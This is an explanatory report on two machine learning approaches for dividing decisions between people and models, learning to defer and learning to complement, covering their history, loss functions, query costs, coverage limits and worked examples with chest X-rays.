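# Learning to complement and learning to defer: two objectives for combining human and AI judgement

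## Two ways to divide work between a person and a model

Learning to defer and learning to complement are two machine learning approaches to tasks that a model and a person can both do. Learning to defer means training a system that sends each case to either the model or the person and uses only that one's answer. Learning to complement means training or building a system to make the joint decision as accurate as possible, usually by computing one answer from both. Researchers have proposed such systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, content moderation and sorting galaxy images. Both approaches start from the observation that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so a good division of work could beat either alone.

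For example, a radiologist and an image classifier might both have to decide whether a chest X-ray shows an airspace opacity, a cloudy patch where the lung should be full of air. A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "opacity" and "no opacity", usually with a probability for each. The radiologist is the human expert, which in this literature means anyone who supplies the human answer, including volunteers. Experts also make errors. In the chest X-rays used by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, three readers were right about this finding on roughly 89%, 94% and 80% of the images.

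### Three arrangements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most ways of teaming a person with a model to three basic workflows. All three fit the X-ray task.

The hospital can give each scan to either the classifier or the radiologist. A component called the rejector takes the scan as input and assigns it to one of them, whose answer is final. The radiologist never opens the scans assigned to the classifier. Online content moderation often works this way. A model catches the obviously prohibited posts, and the ambiguous ones go to a moderator who understands the cultural context.

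The hospital can also fuse the two answers. The radiologist and the classifier read the scan separately, and a fixed rule or a second model computes the final answer from both. Suppose the classifier gives a 70% probability of an opacity and the radiologist answers "no opacity". If past readings show that this radiologist very rarely misses an opacity, a sensible fusion rule will output "no opacity". Nalisnick and colleagues mention a project that found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

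In the third arrangement, assistance, the radiologist sees the classifier's output and then decides. This differs from handing over in who has the authority to decide. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes assistance as a set-up in which the human always makes the decision and the system controls only what information the human sees. No formula fixes the weight given to the model's answer, so the outcome depends on how people treat the advice they see, which only experiments with people can show.

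The first two arrangements differ in when the system chooses. A rejector chooses before the radiologist has looked at the scan, so it has to predict how well the radiologist would do. A fusion rule chooses after both the radiologist and the classifier have answered, so it can take their disagreement into account. This requires the radiologist to read every scan that the system fuses, whereas handing over saves the radiologist's time on every scan that the classifier keeps.

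### Terms for measuring the result

Joint accuracy is the share of all cases on which the final decision is right, whether the person or the model made it. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone. Suppose a classifier decides 600 of 1,000 scans alone and is right on 582 of them, while a radiologist decides the other 400 and is right on 360. Coverage is 60% and joint accuracy is 94.2%. The classifier's 97% accuracy on its own 600 scans is misleadingly high because it excludes the hard cases.

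Whether 94.2% is a good result depends on how accurate the radiologist and the classifier would have been alone. A combined system achieves complementarity when it does better than either the person or the model alone. If the radiologist would have been right on 92% of all 1,000 scans and the classifier on 88%, this system achieves complementarity. If the radiologist would have been right on 95%, the system would have saved time but lost accuracy.

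A rejector or a fusion rule can work well only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Of the scans to which the classifier gives a 70% chance of opacity, about 70% should show one. The weakest form of calibration, as Nalisnick and colleagues define it, only requires the probabilities to match the overall frequency of each class. If half the scans in a collection show an opacity, a classifier that outputs 50% for every scan passes this test, but its output gives a rejector no basis for choosing which scans to hand over. The rejector needs estimates fine enough to distinguish the kinds of scan on which the radiologist is better from those on which the classifier is.

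Side information is any fact about a case that the person can see and the model cannot. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the example of a patient's oral history, which an emergency doctor hears but a decision-support system may never receive. They also cite research on acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where doctors deciding whether to admit a patient may consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants (drugs that slow clotting), a factor the standard nine-variable risk score omits.

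Side information, which the person has but the recorded data lacks, is one reason to ask a person, since it lets them outperform even the best possible predictor built on that data. But the rejector has to choose between the person and the model without access to it. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that some of the rejector's excess error will therefore probably remain however well it learns.

### From the reject option to two names

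The idea that a machine might withhold an answer is much older than the terms "learning to complement" and "learning to defer". In a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation added a "rejection channel" to machines that read printed characters. The machine computes the probability of each character given the marks it has scanned. It accepts the most probable character if that probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the case. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

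The threshold follows from the penalties assigned to the possible outcomes. If the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its best guess has less than an 80% chance of being right. A later paper, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. *Learning with Rejection*, which credits Chow with the first study of this trade-off, gives more recent examples of what a rejection might require, such as additional medical tests or transferring a call from an automated telephone system to a customer representative.

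Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the work that grew out of this in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. The case may be ambiguous, in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between the data and the class, or it may be novel, too unlike the training data. They list three benefits: the model performs better on the cases it keeps, users trust it more, and people save time because they decide only a small number of cases.

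Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same loss of 0.2, whether the person who takes the case is excellent at such cases or hopeless. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected to this in *Predict Responsibly* and introduced the name "learning to defer" for their alternative, which replaces the constant with the loss that the actual decision-maker incurs on that case. They give the example of a model for detecting melanoma that is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. A reject option would pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also defer more readily on illnesses that the doctor knows well.

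Madras and colleagues showed that the older approach is a special case of theirs in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example. They were also concerned with fairness, which has since become less prominent in discussions of deferral. If the human decision-maker is biased against some group, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the human. Real records of human decisions were hard to get, so they tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some strongly biased and some inconsistent.

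The second name comes from *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020). Systems that decide when to consult a person already existed, but Wilder and colleagues criticised their designers for still training the predictive model to be as accurate as possible by itself. A model of limited capacity cannot be good at everything, and capacity used on cases people find easy is partly wasted. They therefore jointly trained the model and the rule for consulting a person to improve the team's results, and tested this on galaxy images and on slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients.

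The two proposals are closer than their names suggest. Madras and colleagues had also trained the predictor and the rule for passing cases to a person with a single loss. Wilder and colleagues' formulation allows the system to combine the human answer with its own, but one of their two families of methods worked better in practice when it adopted the human answer each time it asked for one. That version hands cases over at run time, and it complements the person's weak spots through the way the model learns.

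### What "complement" has come to mean

Later papers use "complement" in different senses. In recent work on medical images, it usually means fusing human and AI judgements. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to reach a decision: the AI predicts alone, it defers to an expert, or it makes a joint decision with the expert. The paper assigns the first two to learning to defer, and the first and third to learning to complement. Under this definition, the version of Wilder and colleagues' system that adopts the human answer would count as deferral, even though their paper's title uses the word "complement".

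Other papers do not distinguish the two objectives. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) treats "learning to defer" and "learning to complement humans" as two names for one subject, which it calls "deferral collaboration". Its system sends each decision to either a person or an algorithm and never combines their outputs, but the paper still describes the algorithm's policy as complementary because it specialises in the decisions that people handle less well. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses "complement" in the same way, for a model paired with a rejector.

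So "complementing" can refer to how the model learns, to how the system computes the final answer, or to something no different from deferral. To interpret a claim that complementing outperforms deferring, a reader needs to check which of these the comparison varied. Training a model around a person's weaknesses and combining the model's answer with the person's are independent design choices.

### Accuracy against human time

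The confusion affects the usual summary of the difference, which is only partly right. In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) write that learning to defer prioritizes the efficient use of human time, while learning to complement prioritizes maximizing joint accuracy.

Deferral systems are seldom trained to minimise the time people spend, so describing deferral as a way to save time fits its literature badly. Madras and colleagues set out to optimise the output of the "system as a whole", and their basic objective has no penalty for passing a case to a person, although one can be added as an optional term. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) say the reason to defer is to make predictions more accurate. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the goal as finding the classifier and rejector that minimise the loss of the system. Pugnana and colleagues observe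 that most of the deferral literature sets the cost of asking an expert to zero. Saving time is still one of the motives for deferral, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* names it alongside reducing error.

A deferral system that only minimises error may save no time. If the radiologist is better than the classifier on every kind of scan, the most accurate policy is to send every scan to the radiologist. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues expected this problem in their own system, which can both defer and fuse. In the settings they studied, human experts generally outperform the classifier, so an unconstrained system would almost never let the classifier decide alone. To prevent this, they set a minimum coverage during training.

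In learning to complement, Wilder and colleagues subtract a query cost, measured in units of the team's utility, each time the system consults a person. The basic learning-to-defer objective of Madras and colleagues has no such term for human effort.

Even so, the summary describes many of the systems built since. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues report that most methods for complementing, by which they mean fusion, ignore the time and effort that collaboration takes. For instance, the system of Pitawela and colleagues takes a label from the user for each image and outputs a corrected one, so the user still has to look at every image. A system that hands some cases over to a person saves them from working on the rest, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

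But fusion can also work when a person answers only some of the cases. Pugnana and colleagues describe a system that asks an expert about at most a set share of cases and fuses the reply with the model's own information. Deferral is the special case in which the expert replies with a prediction and the system outputs it unchanged.

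## The two objectives in formulas and in a worked example

Writing both objectives in the same symbols shows exactly how deferral and fusion are related. Let x be all the information the system has about a case, such as the pixels of a scan, and let y be the correct class. The model's own answer is f(x) and the person's answer is h. The rule r(x), called the rejector in a deferral system, equals 1 if the system asks the person about the case and 0 if it does not. The error e of an answer is 1 if the answer differs from y and 0 if it matches. The query cost c is measured in units of error.

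Learning to defer minimises the average of this loss over all cases:

(1 − r(x)) · e(f(x)) + r(x) · (e(h) + c)

Only one half of the sum applies to any given case. If the system keeps the case, r(x) is 0 and the loss is 1 if the model is wrong. If the system hands the case over, the loss is c, plus 1 if the person is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give the loss in this form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, with the query cost as an optional addition that may vary by case. A hospital could then set a higher cost for a CT scan with hundreds of slices than for a single X-ray. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the cost as a separate term, c times the share of cases handed over, which is equivalent when c is constant.

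Wilder and colleagues start from utility instead of loss. In the simplest version a correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and consulting the person deducts c. After a consultation the system outputs m(x, h), an answer that may depend on both the case and the person's reply. Maximising the team's average utility is then the same as minimising the average of

(1 − r(x)) · e(f(x)) + r(x) · (e(m(x, h)) + c)

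This is the deferral loss with e(m(x, h)) in place of e(h). If the system always adopts the person's answer, then m(x, h) = h and the two objectives are identical.

The objectives therefore differ in whether the system may fuse the answers or must adopt the person's answer unchanged, and in the query cost assigned to human time. A designer can make these two choices independently, so either kind of system can have a query cost of zero or a high one. With fusion, h need not be a class. Pugnana and colleagues allow it to be a degree of certainty, the result of an extra test or a whole medical report, none of which could serve as the final answer by itself.

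Both formulas require past cases with a known correct class and a recorded human answer. Gao and colleagues point out that research on deferral has generally assumed a correct label for every training case, and that historical data in many important settings don't meet this assumption. Even where labels exist, "correct" may mean agreement with a consensus. In the galaxy data that Wilder and colleagues used, y is the consensus of more than 30 volunteers and h is the label from one of them. The error e jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

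### What a query cost does

A query cost of 0.05 means that asking the human is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct final answer by at least five percentage points, or one error prevented per 20 human readings. If some errors count for more than others, what a given query cost represents depends on their weights. In one set of experiments, Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer twice as heavily as a false alarm. On that scale, a query cost of 0.1 equals one twentieth of a missed cancer.

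For a model that is already trained, Soen and colleagues give the ideal deferral rule, which they call Chow's rule. The system hands a case to the person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least c. When c is zero and every error counts the same, this becomes the rule that Mozannar and Sontag derive, in which the system hands over a case if the person's chance of being right on such cases is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class.

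An ideal fusion system makes the same comparison, but with the accuracy of the best fused answer in place of the person's accuracy. This is harder to compute because the system has to decide whether to ask before it knows the reply. In one of Wilder and colleagues' methods, the system estimates how likely the person is to give each possible reply, then works out the best final answer for each reply and its expected utility. It averages these utilities, weighted by the replies' estimated probabilities, subtracts c, and asks only if the result is higher than the expected utility of the model's answer alone.

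When the cost of human time, c, is zero, an ideal fusion system can consult the person on every case. It can ignore any reply that does not help, so asking never lowers its accuracy. A deferral system cannot ignore a reply, so its ideal rule still leaves the model to decide the cases on which the model is better. The usual claim that deferral saves human time and complementing maximises accuracy therefore holds when c is zero, but it can fail when c is positive.

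### A batch of 1,000 cases

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases, 700 easy and 300 hard, shows how much each choice matters. On the easy cases, the model is right 97% of the time, the person 95% and a fused answer 98%. On the hard cases, the model is right 70% of the time, the person 85% and a fused answer 90%. The system can tell easy cases from hard ones but cannot tell cases apart within each group.

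| Policy | Human readings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 0 | 889 |
| Person decides every case | 1,000 | 920 |
| Hand over the hard cases | 300 | 934 |
| Fuse the hard cases | 300 | 949 |
| Fuse every case | 1,000 | 956 |

Handing over the hard cases already achieves complementarity. Fusing the human and AI judgements on those cases adds 15 correct answers without any more human readings. Extending fusion to the easy cases requires 700 more readings and adds only 7 correct answers, or one for every 100 readings.

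Dividing the gains by the readings gives the query costs at which each policy stops being worthwhile. Handing over a hard case raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.15, and fusing it raises the chance by 0.20. Fusing an easy case raises it by only 0.01. Handing over an easy case lowers it by 0.02, so a deferral system never does this at any cost. The ideal systems would behave as follows:

| Query cost | Deferral: readings | Deferral: correct | Fusion: readings | Fusion: correct |
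|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 934 | 1,000 | 956 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 934 | 300 | 949 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 889 | 300 | 949 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 889 | 0 | 889 |

At a cost of zero, the fusion system uses more than three times as much human time as the deferral system. At 0.05, both use the same amount. At 0.17, only the fusion system consults anyone, because each reading is worth more when combined with the model's output. Whether a system fuses therefore does not determine how much human time it uses.

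A fusion system in which the person reads every case would get 956 answers right, 22 more than the 934 from a deferral system in which the person reads 300. Of those 22, 15 come from fusing and 7 from the additional readings. A study that reports only the total gap doesn't show how much of it a deferral system could have closed with more human time. In this batch, more human time would not have closed any of it, because the person is worse than the model on the remaining 700 cases.

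### Setting a coverage target instead of a price

Choosing c is awkward in practice. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a cost of rejection is hard to set when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. A hospital may not know how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed opacity, but it probably knows that its radiologists can read 300 of the day's 1,000 scans.

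The alternative is to set a minimum coverage, say 70%, and minimise errors while asking about at most the other 30% of cases. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, for a given model and a given way of using the reply, the best rule is to ask only where asking would reduce the expected loss by more than a threshold. The allowed share of cases determines the threshold, which is never below zero, so the system leaves part of the share unused if asking about more cases would not help.

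This has the same form as the rule with a query cost, with the threshold in place of c. A limit on human readings therefore implies a query cost, even if nobody states one. For classifiers that simply abstain, Franc and colleagues had already proved that three ways of posing the problem lead to the same type of threshold rule: a fixed cost per rejection, a minimum coverage, and a maximum error rate on the cases the classifier accepts. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this equivalence to meet a limit on the rejection rate. Its algorithm runs a binary search over possible costs and trains a fixed-cost classifier at each one it tries.

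The equivalence is more complicated when many cases lie exactly on the threshold. Suppose the radiologist in the example has time for only 150 readings. The deferral system hands over all 300 hard cases if the query cost is just below 0.15 and none if it is just above. To use exactly 150 readings, it has to pick half of the hard cases at random, which gives an average of 911.5 correct answers. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues includes a probability of acceptance for this situation.

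The same jumps make it hard to reach a chosen coverage by adjusting a cost. In the example, raising the cost from 0.19 to 0.21 moves the fusion system's coverage from 70% to 100%, and lowering it from 0.011 to 0.009 moves coverage from 70% to 0%. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues report that when they trained real systems, small changes to the weight on human effort also often made coverage collapse to 0% or 100%. They enforce their minimum coverage with a penalty in the training loss, which is zero when the model's average share of cases meets the target and grows with the square of any shortfall. The weight on this penalty increases during training, so early training mostly improves accuracy and later training enforces the target.

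Another option is to train the system once and move the threshold afterwards. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical because ranking the test cases requires having them all in advance. Pugnana and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the threshold on a separate set of calibration cases and then applying it to new ones. But Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model trained for 60% coverage and one trained for 20% had quite different accuracies when their thresholds were moved through the same range, so a model trained for one workload may be a poor choice for another.

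A query cost and a limit on deferrals also have different effects when the share of hard cases changes. If 500 of the next 1,000 cases are hard, a deferral system with a query cost of 0.05 hands over all 500. A system with a 30% limit hands over 300 and leaves the other 200 with the model. A query cost keeps the threshold for handing over a case constant and lets the readers' workload vary, which suits a service that can call in more staff, while a limit suits a department with a fixed number of readers.

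In both formulas, human reading is only an expense. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) mentions that even where models outperform people, human involvement can address safety concerns such as the effect of a change in the data. The formulas omit this benefit, so a designer who values it has to add it separately, for instance by requiring a minimum number of human readings.

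### Why two classes often produce a tie

The example assumed that fusion is more accurate than the person on hard cases. Whether this is possible depends on how much information the person's reply contains. When there are two classes and the person gives a bare label, meaning an answer with no indication of confidence, ideal fusion is usually no more accurate than ideal deferral. The argument below uses only elementary probability and was derived for this report, not taken from a published proof.

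For a given scan x, a radiologist answers either "opacity" or "no opacity". A fusion rule must specify a final answer for each reply, so it has four options: always output "opacity", always output "no opacity", copy the radiologist's answer, or reverse it.

Let p be the probability of the more likely class given x, and let a be the probability that the radiologist is right on scans like x. The better of the two fixed answers is right with probability p, copying the radiologist's answer is right with probability a, and reversing it is right with probability 1 − a. Ideal fusion has an accuracy equal to the largest of these three probabilities. Ideal deferral has an accuracy equal to the larger of p and a, because it can only give the fixed answer or hand the case to the radiologist, which amounts to copying.

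Fusion therefore does better only if reversing is the best option, which requires a to be below 1 − p. Since p is at least 50%, the radiologist would have to be worse than chance on scans like this one. If the model is 70% sure, for example, the radiologist must be right less than 30% of the time. This could happen with a reader who consistently mistakes a harmless artefact for disease, but it should be rare among competent experts. A query cost doesn't change this condition, because copying and reversing both require a reading and the fixed answers don't.

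The tie holds even if the radiologist has side information, because any resulting increase in a raises the accuracy of copying equally for both kinds of system.

This limits how the 1,000-case example can apply to a two-class task. Suppose the 300 hard cases consist of two groups. On 100 of them the model is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and on the other 200 the model is right 57.5% of the time and the person 87.5%. The averages are still 70% and 85%. A fusion rule that distinguishes the groups follows the model on the 100 and the person on the 200, and gets 270 of the 300 right, or 90%. A rejector that distinguishes them also gets 270 right, but needs only 200 human readings. Fusion looked better in the table because it used a distinction that was not available to the rejector.

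That can easily happen with real systems. The tie holds between ideal rules that use everything in x, but a trained rejector may be cruder than the fusion rule, or the fusion rule cruder than the rejector. So if fusion does better on a two-class task with bare labels, it is worth checking whether a better rejector would remove the advantage.

Charusaie, Jafari Fesharaki and Samadi (2024), in *Defer-and-Fusion*, say that deferral is not optimal. They report that their method, which can also use the human answer in its own prediction, strictly improves on deferral in theory and in experiments. This cannot be true for every task. If there are two classes, and the person gives only a label and is better than chance on every kind of case, the method cannot improve on deferral with an ideal rejector.

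### How a third class breaks the tie

With three classes, a fusion rule assigns one of three final answers to each of the human's three possible replies, so there are 27 possible rules. A deferral system can use only four of them, the three that give the same answer whatever the human replies and the one that copies the human's reply. Some of the other 23 can be much better.

In another hypothetical case, a model is given a blurred photograph and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat", 0.5 to "dog" and 0 to "fox". When a photograph like this shows a cat, the person answers "cat" 90% of the time and "fox" 10% of the time. When it shows a dog, the person answers "dog" 60% of the time and "fox" 40% of the time.

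The model alone can do no better than 50%. The person is right 75% of the time, the average of 90% and 60%, so the ideal deferral system defers to the person and reaches 75%. A fusion system also accepts the replies "cat" and "dog", which in this example are always right. When the person says "fox", it uses the model's output to rule out foxes and the person's record to choose between cat and dog. The person says "fox" four times as often for dogs as for cats, so the system answers "dog" and is right in 80% of these cases. Overall, it is right 95% of the time. The person's wrong answers are still useful evidence, and to use them the system needs only the model's output and a table of how often this person gives each reply for each class.

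The higher accuracy also makes consulting the person more worthwhile. Handing the photograph to the person improves on the model's accuracy by 0.25, while fusing the two judgements improves on it by 0.45, so at a query cost of 0.3 only the fusion system would consult the person.

Pugnana and colleagues construct a more extreme example in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The model receives one fact, perhaps a pattern in the vital signs, and the expert learns the other from the patient's oral history. Each can narrow the four diagnoses to two but has to guess between them, so each is right half the time. Any system that chooses between the model and the expert using only the model's input is also right half the time, while a system that receives both facts is always right.

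The expert's label alone would be enough here too. Suppose the model has narrowed the diagnosis to A or C and the expert has narrowed it to A or B. The expert guesses B, and the model would have guessed C. Both are wrong, but the expert would only say B after ruling out C and D, so the fusion system can conclude that the diagnosis is A, which neither of them guessed.

### How graded confidence breaks the tie

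Fusion can also win with only two classes if the person says how sure they are. In a last hypothetical example, the model is 80% sure of its answer in every case. The person feels sure in half of the cases and is right in 99% of that half. In the other half, they are right 60% of the time. The model is right 80% of the time in both halves, and its errors are independent of the person's.

A rejector decides before the person reads the case, so it can only use the person's average accuracy of 79.5%. Because this is slightly lower than the model's accuracy, the rejector leaves every case to the model and reaches 80%. In a fusion system, the person gives an answer and a confidence level for every case, and the system uses the person's answer when they feel sure and the model's when they do not. It is right on 99% of one half and 80% of the other, or 89.5% overall. This is a gain of 0.095 per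 case read, so fusion is worthwhile only if the query cost is below 0.095.

Nalisnick and colleagues treat the person's answer as a single draw from an internal set of probabilities. A radiologist who leans slightly towards "opacity" and one who is almost certain of it may both say "opacity", and the fusion rule then receives the same input from both. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even the best possible fusion of one such label with the model's output loses some of the distinctions the person was making. Several independent answers would gradually recover the missing probabilities, but each would take more human time.

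Their analysis also identifies when a rejector performs worse because it lacks side information. The rejector loses nothing if the person's accuracy stays on the same side of the model's confidence whatever the side information is. In the example, the person's accuracy can be either 99% or 60%, which fall on opposite sides of the model's 80% confidence. Once the person has looked at the case, their stated confidence gives the fusion system some of this hidden information.

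In the example, the person only has to say "sure" or "unsure", and the system can learn from past cases that these words correspond to 99% and 60%. This helps because people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence, as Nalisnick and colleagues note. The approach fails if the person feels sure equally often when right and when wrong.

Pugnana and colleagues tested both kinds of reply on about 4,400 chest X-rays, using the two-class task of deciding whether a patient was healthy. With bare labels, fusion performed about the same as deferral. Every method barely exceeded the expert's own accuracy. When the system instead received a probability for each of four findings, fusion outperformed deferral by up to about 5%. The largest gain came at 10% coverage, where the expert answered nine cases in ten.

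The results match the theory, but the experiment favours graded replies more than hospital practice would. The probabilities came from the share of physicians, at least three per image, who reported each finding. The simulated bare label was one random draw based on those shares. The fusion system therefore received the pooled opinion of several readers about four findings, while the deferral system received one yes-or-no answer. A single radiologist's stated confidence would probably contain less information than the pooled opinion, and the experiment does not show how much of the 5% would remain.

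## How a model learns when to hand a case over

Without a query cost, the ideal rejector hands a case over when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose 70% of the scans that look like a given one show an opacity. A model that answers "opacity" will be right on 70% of them, and no model can do better from the image alone. The rejector should therefore hand the scan to a radiologist who is right on 85% of such scans, but not to one who is right on only 60%.

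Mozannar and Sontag prove that no other deferral rule makes fewer errors. They consider each kind of case separately. Since the answer to one case does not change the error on any other, picking the better answerer every time gives the lowest total error. Even a model that is 95% sure should therefore hand a case to a person who is right 99% of the time.

In practice, the system has to estimate both probabilities from records of past cases. Mozannar and colleagues point out that these records are expensive because each needs a human answer as well as a correct label. Some methods estimate the two probabilities separately and then compare them, while others train the classifier and the rejector together.

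### Replacing the fixed penalty

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty of the older reject option with the decision-maker's own loss on each case, plus an optional penalty for deferring. If the decision-maker had an expected loss of 0.15 on every case and the deferral penalty were 0.05, the system would behave exactly like a reject option with a penalty of 0.20.

Madras and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one adds two thresholds to the score of an existing model and passes on any case whose score falls between them. This rule depends only on the score, so two cases with the same score are handled the same way, even if the decision-maker is reliable on one and unreliable on the other. The other version trains a second output, which gives the probability of passing the case on. That probability depends on both x and the model's prediction, so it can differ between two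 cases with the same score.

They tested both on two sets of real records with simulated decision-makers. The task on COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, was to predict who would reoffend. The task on the second set, which contains health insurance records, was to predict whether a patient scored above zero on an index of other illnesses. Each simulated decision-maker was a neural network like the model, but with one extra fact about each case. On the health records, this was the patient's main group of conditions, and it cut the error rate from the model's 21% to 16%. On COMPAS, it was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, and it cut the error rate from 29% to 24%. That fact reveals the answer for every violent reoffender, so it is a bigger advantage than any judge would have.

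The first decision-maker was accurate but trained without regard to fairness. Madras and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap in false positive and false negative rates between two groups, defined by race on COMPAS and by age on the health records. Deferral gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reject option, and most of the benefit came from the model's fairer decisions. For the second decision-maker, they trained a network to treat the groups unequally. The deferring model partly offset this by passing on a different share of each group's cases.

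The third decision-maker was inconsistent. Madras and colleagues flipped 30% of its answers on one subgroup (younger defendants in COMPAS, men in the health data), which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferral systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker. They passed on more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the one where it wasn't. On COMPAS, accuracy rose as the system passed on roughly the first 40% of cases. With the reject option, the first 10% of cases passed on helped little more than the last 10%.

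A combined system can also be less fair than either decision-maker alone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who labelled 90% of tweets correctly, whether or not they were in African-American English. The gap in false positive rates between the two kinds of tweet was 0.03 for this moderator and 0.226 for the classifier. It rose to 0.449 when each tweet went to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. A hospital or platform that cares about such gaps therefore has to measure them on the combined system.

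### Handing over as an extra class

Madras and colleagues' loss function can fail badly with a large neural network. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to hand anything over. The network fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training loss fell towards zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed the same, and the model always looked like the better choice on those images.

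Their alternative treats "hand over" as one more class. For the X-ray task, the network outputs three scores, for "opacity", "no opacity" and "hand over". A standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Writing p(k) for the share of option k, the loss on one training case is

−log p(y) − [h = y] · log p(hand over)

where [h = y] is 1 if the person was right on that case and 0 if not.

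If the radiologist was wrong, only the first term remains. It is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the share of the correct class rises. Because the shares add up to 1, raising the correct class's share also lowers the share of "hand over". If the radiologist was right, both terms apply, and training raises the shares of both the correct class and "hand over". Over many similar cases, the share of "hand over" settles at a level that reflects how often the radiologist is right. Once trained, the system takes the option with the largest share.

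In the example above, the class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the radiologist is right 85% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three shares are in proportion to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.85, which gives 38%, 16% and 46%. "Hand over" has the largest share, so the radiologist gets the case. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the model would answer "opacity". Both decisions match the ideal rule.

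A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it yields the ideal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent and that the multiclass extension of Madras and colleagues' loss is not.

The loss depends only on whether the person was right, not on which wrong answer they gave. A deferral system doesn't need that detail, although a fusion system would lose useful evidence without it. Using only correctness also makes missing data easier to fill in. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 of their training photographs, so they trained a model on those to predict when the person would err and used its predictions for 50,000 others.

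### Why comparing separate confidences can fail

A more obvious method is to train a classifier by itself, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and give each case to whichever of the classifier and the person has the higher estimated chance of being right. This method is also consistent, because with unlimited data and flexible models, both estimates would be correct and so would the comparison.

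Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which it fails because the model is too simple. The model can separate classes only with a straight line, and the cases fall into two groups. In the larger group, the person is always right, but no straight line separates the classes, because part of the group needs a complicated curved boundary and in another part the classes overlap completely without the person's side information. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the classes well.

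A classifier trained by itself is fitted with the line that gives the fewest errors over both groups, and it will probably fit neither well. The rejector, trained second, may learn correctly that the person is reliable on the larger group, but the classifier is still poor on the smaller group, where it is needed. If the two are trained together, the classifier can fit only the smaller group while the rejector learns the line between the groups, and the pair then makes as few errors as any system could.

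Mozannar and Sontag then ran 200 similar simulations, each with two groups and 1,000 training cases. Their method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than comparing separate confidences, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. It also matched a system that was given the group of each training case.

But this gain came from a modified version of their loss, which puts an adjustable weight, α, on the first term for cases that the person got right. The weight was set to 0, so the classifier learned nothing from those cases. With α at 1, which gives the standard loss, the system only matched the method that compares confidences. The classifier was still being fitted to the larger group, and a straight line could not fit both groups.

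Setting α to 0 also loses the guarantee of consistency. Suppose the model is 90% sure, and the person is right 60% of the time whatever the correct class is. The model should keep the case. But with α at 0, the share of the model's top class settles at the probability that this class is correct and the person is wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The share of "hand over" settles at 60%, so the person gets the case. This setting, which did best with a model that was too simple, would therefore hand over too many cases with a flexible one.

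The gain was smaller with real human labels. Mozannar and Sontag used a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by many volunteers and drew one volunteer's label at random as the human answer. These answers were right about 95.2% of the time. Their system reached 96.3%, while a system that compares confidences reached 95.1%. Their system also handed over 48% of the images, against about 21% for the other, so some of the 1.2-point difference may come from using more than twice as much human time.

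Joint training helped most when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, the system was right on 70.1% of images, compared with 62.3% for the method that used separate confidences. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two. Research on complementarity separately studies how joint training changes the classifier itself.

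### When the model cannot represent every function

Consistency assumes that the model can represent any function, but many practical systems are far more limited. Developers often keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only its last layer, which limits the model to linear boundaries in the network's representation of the data.

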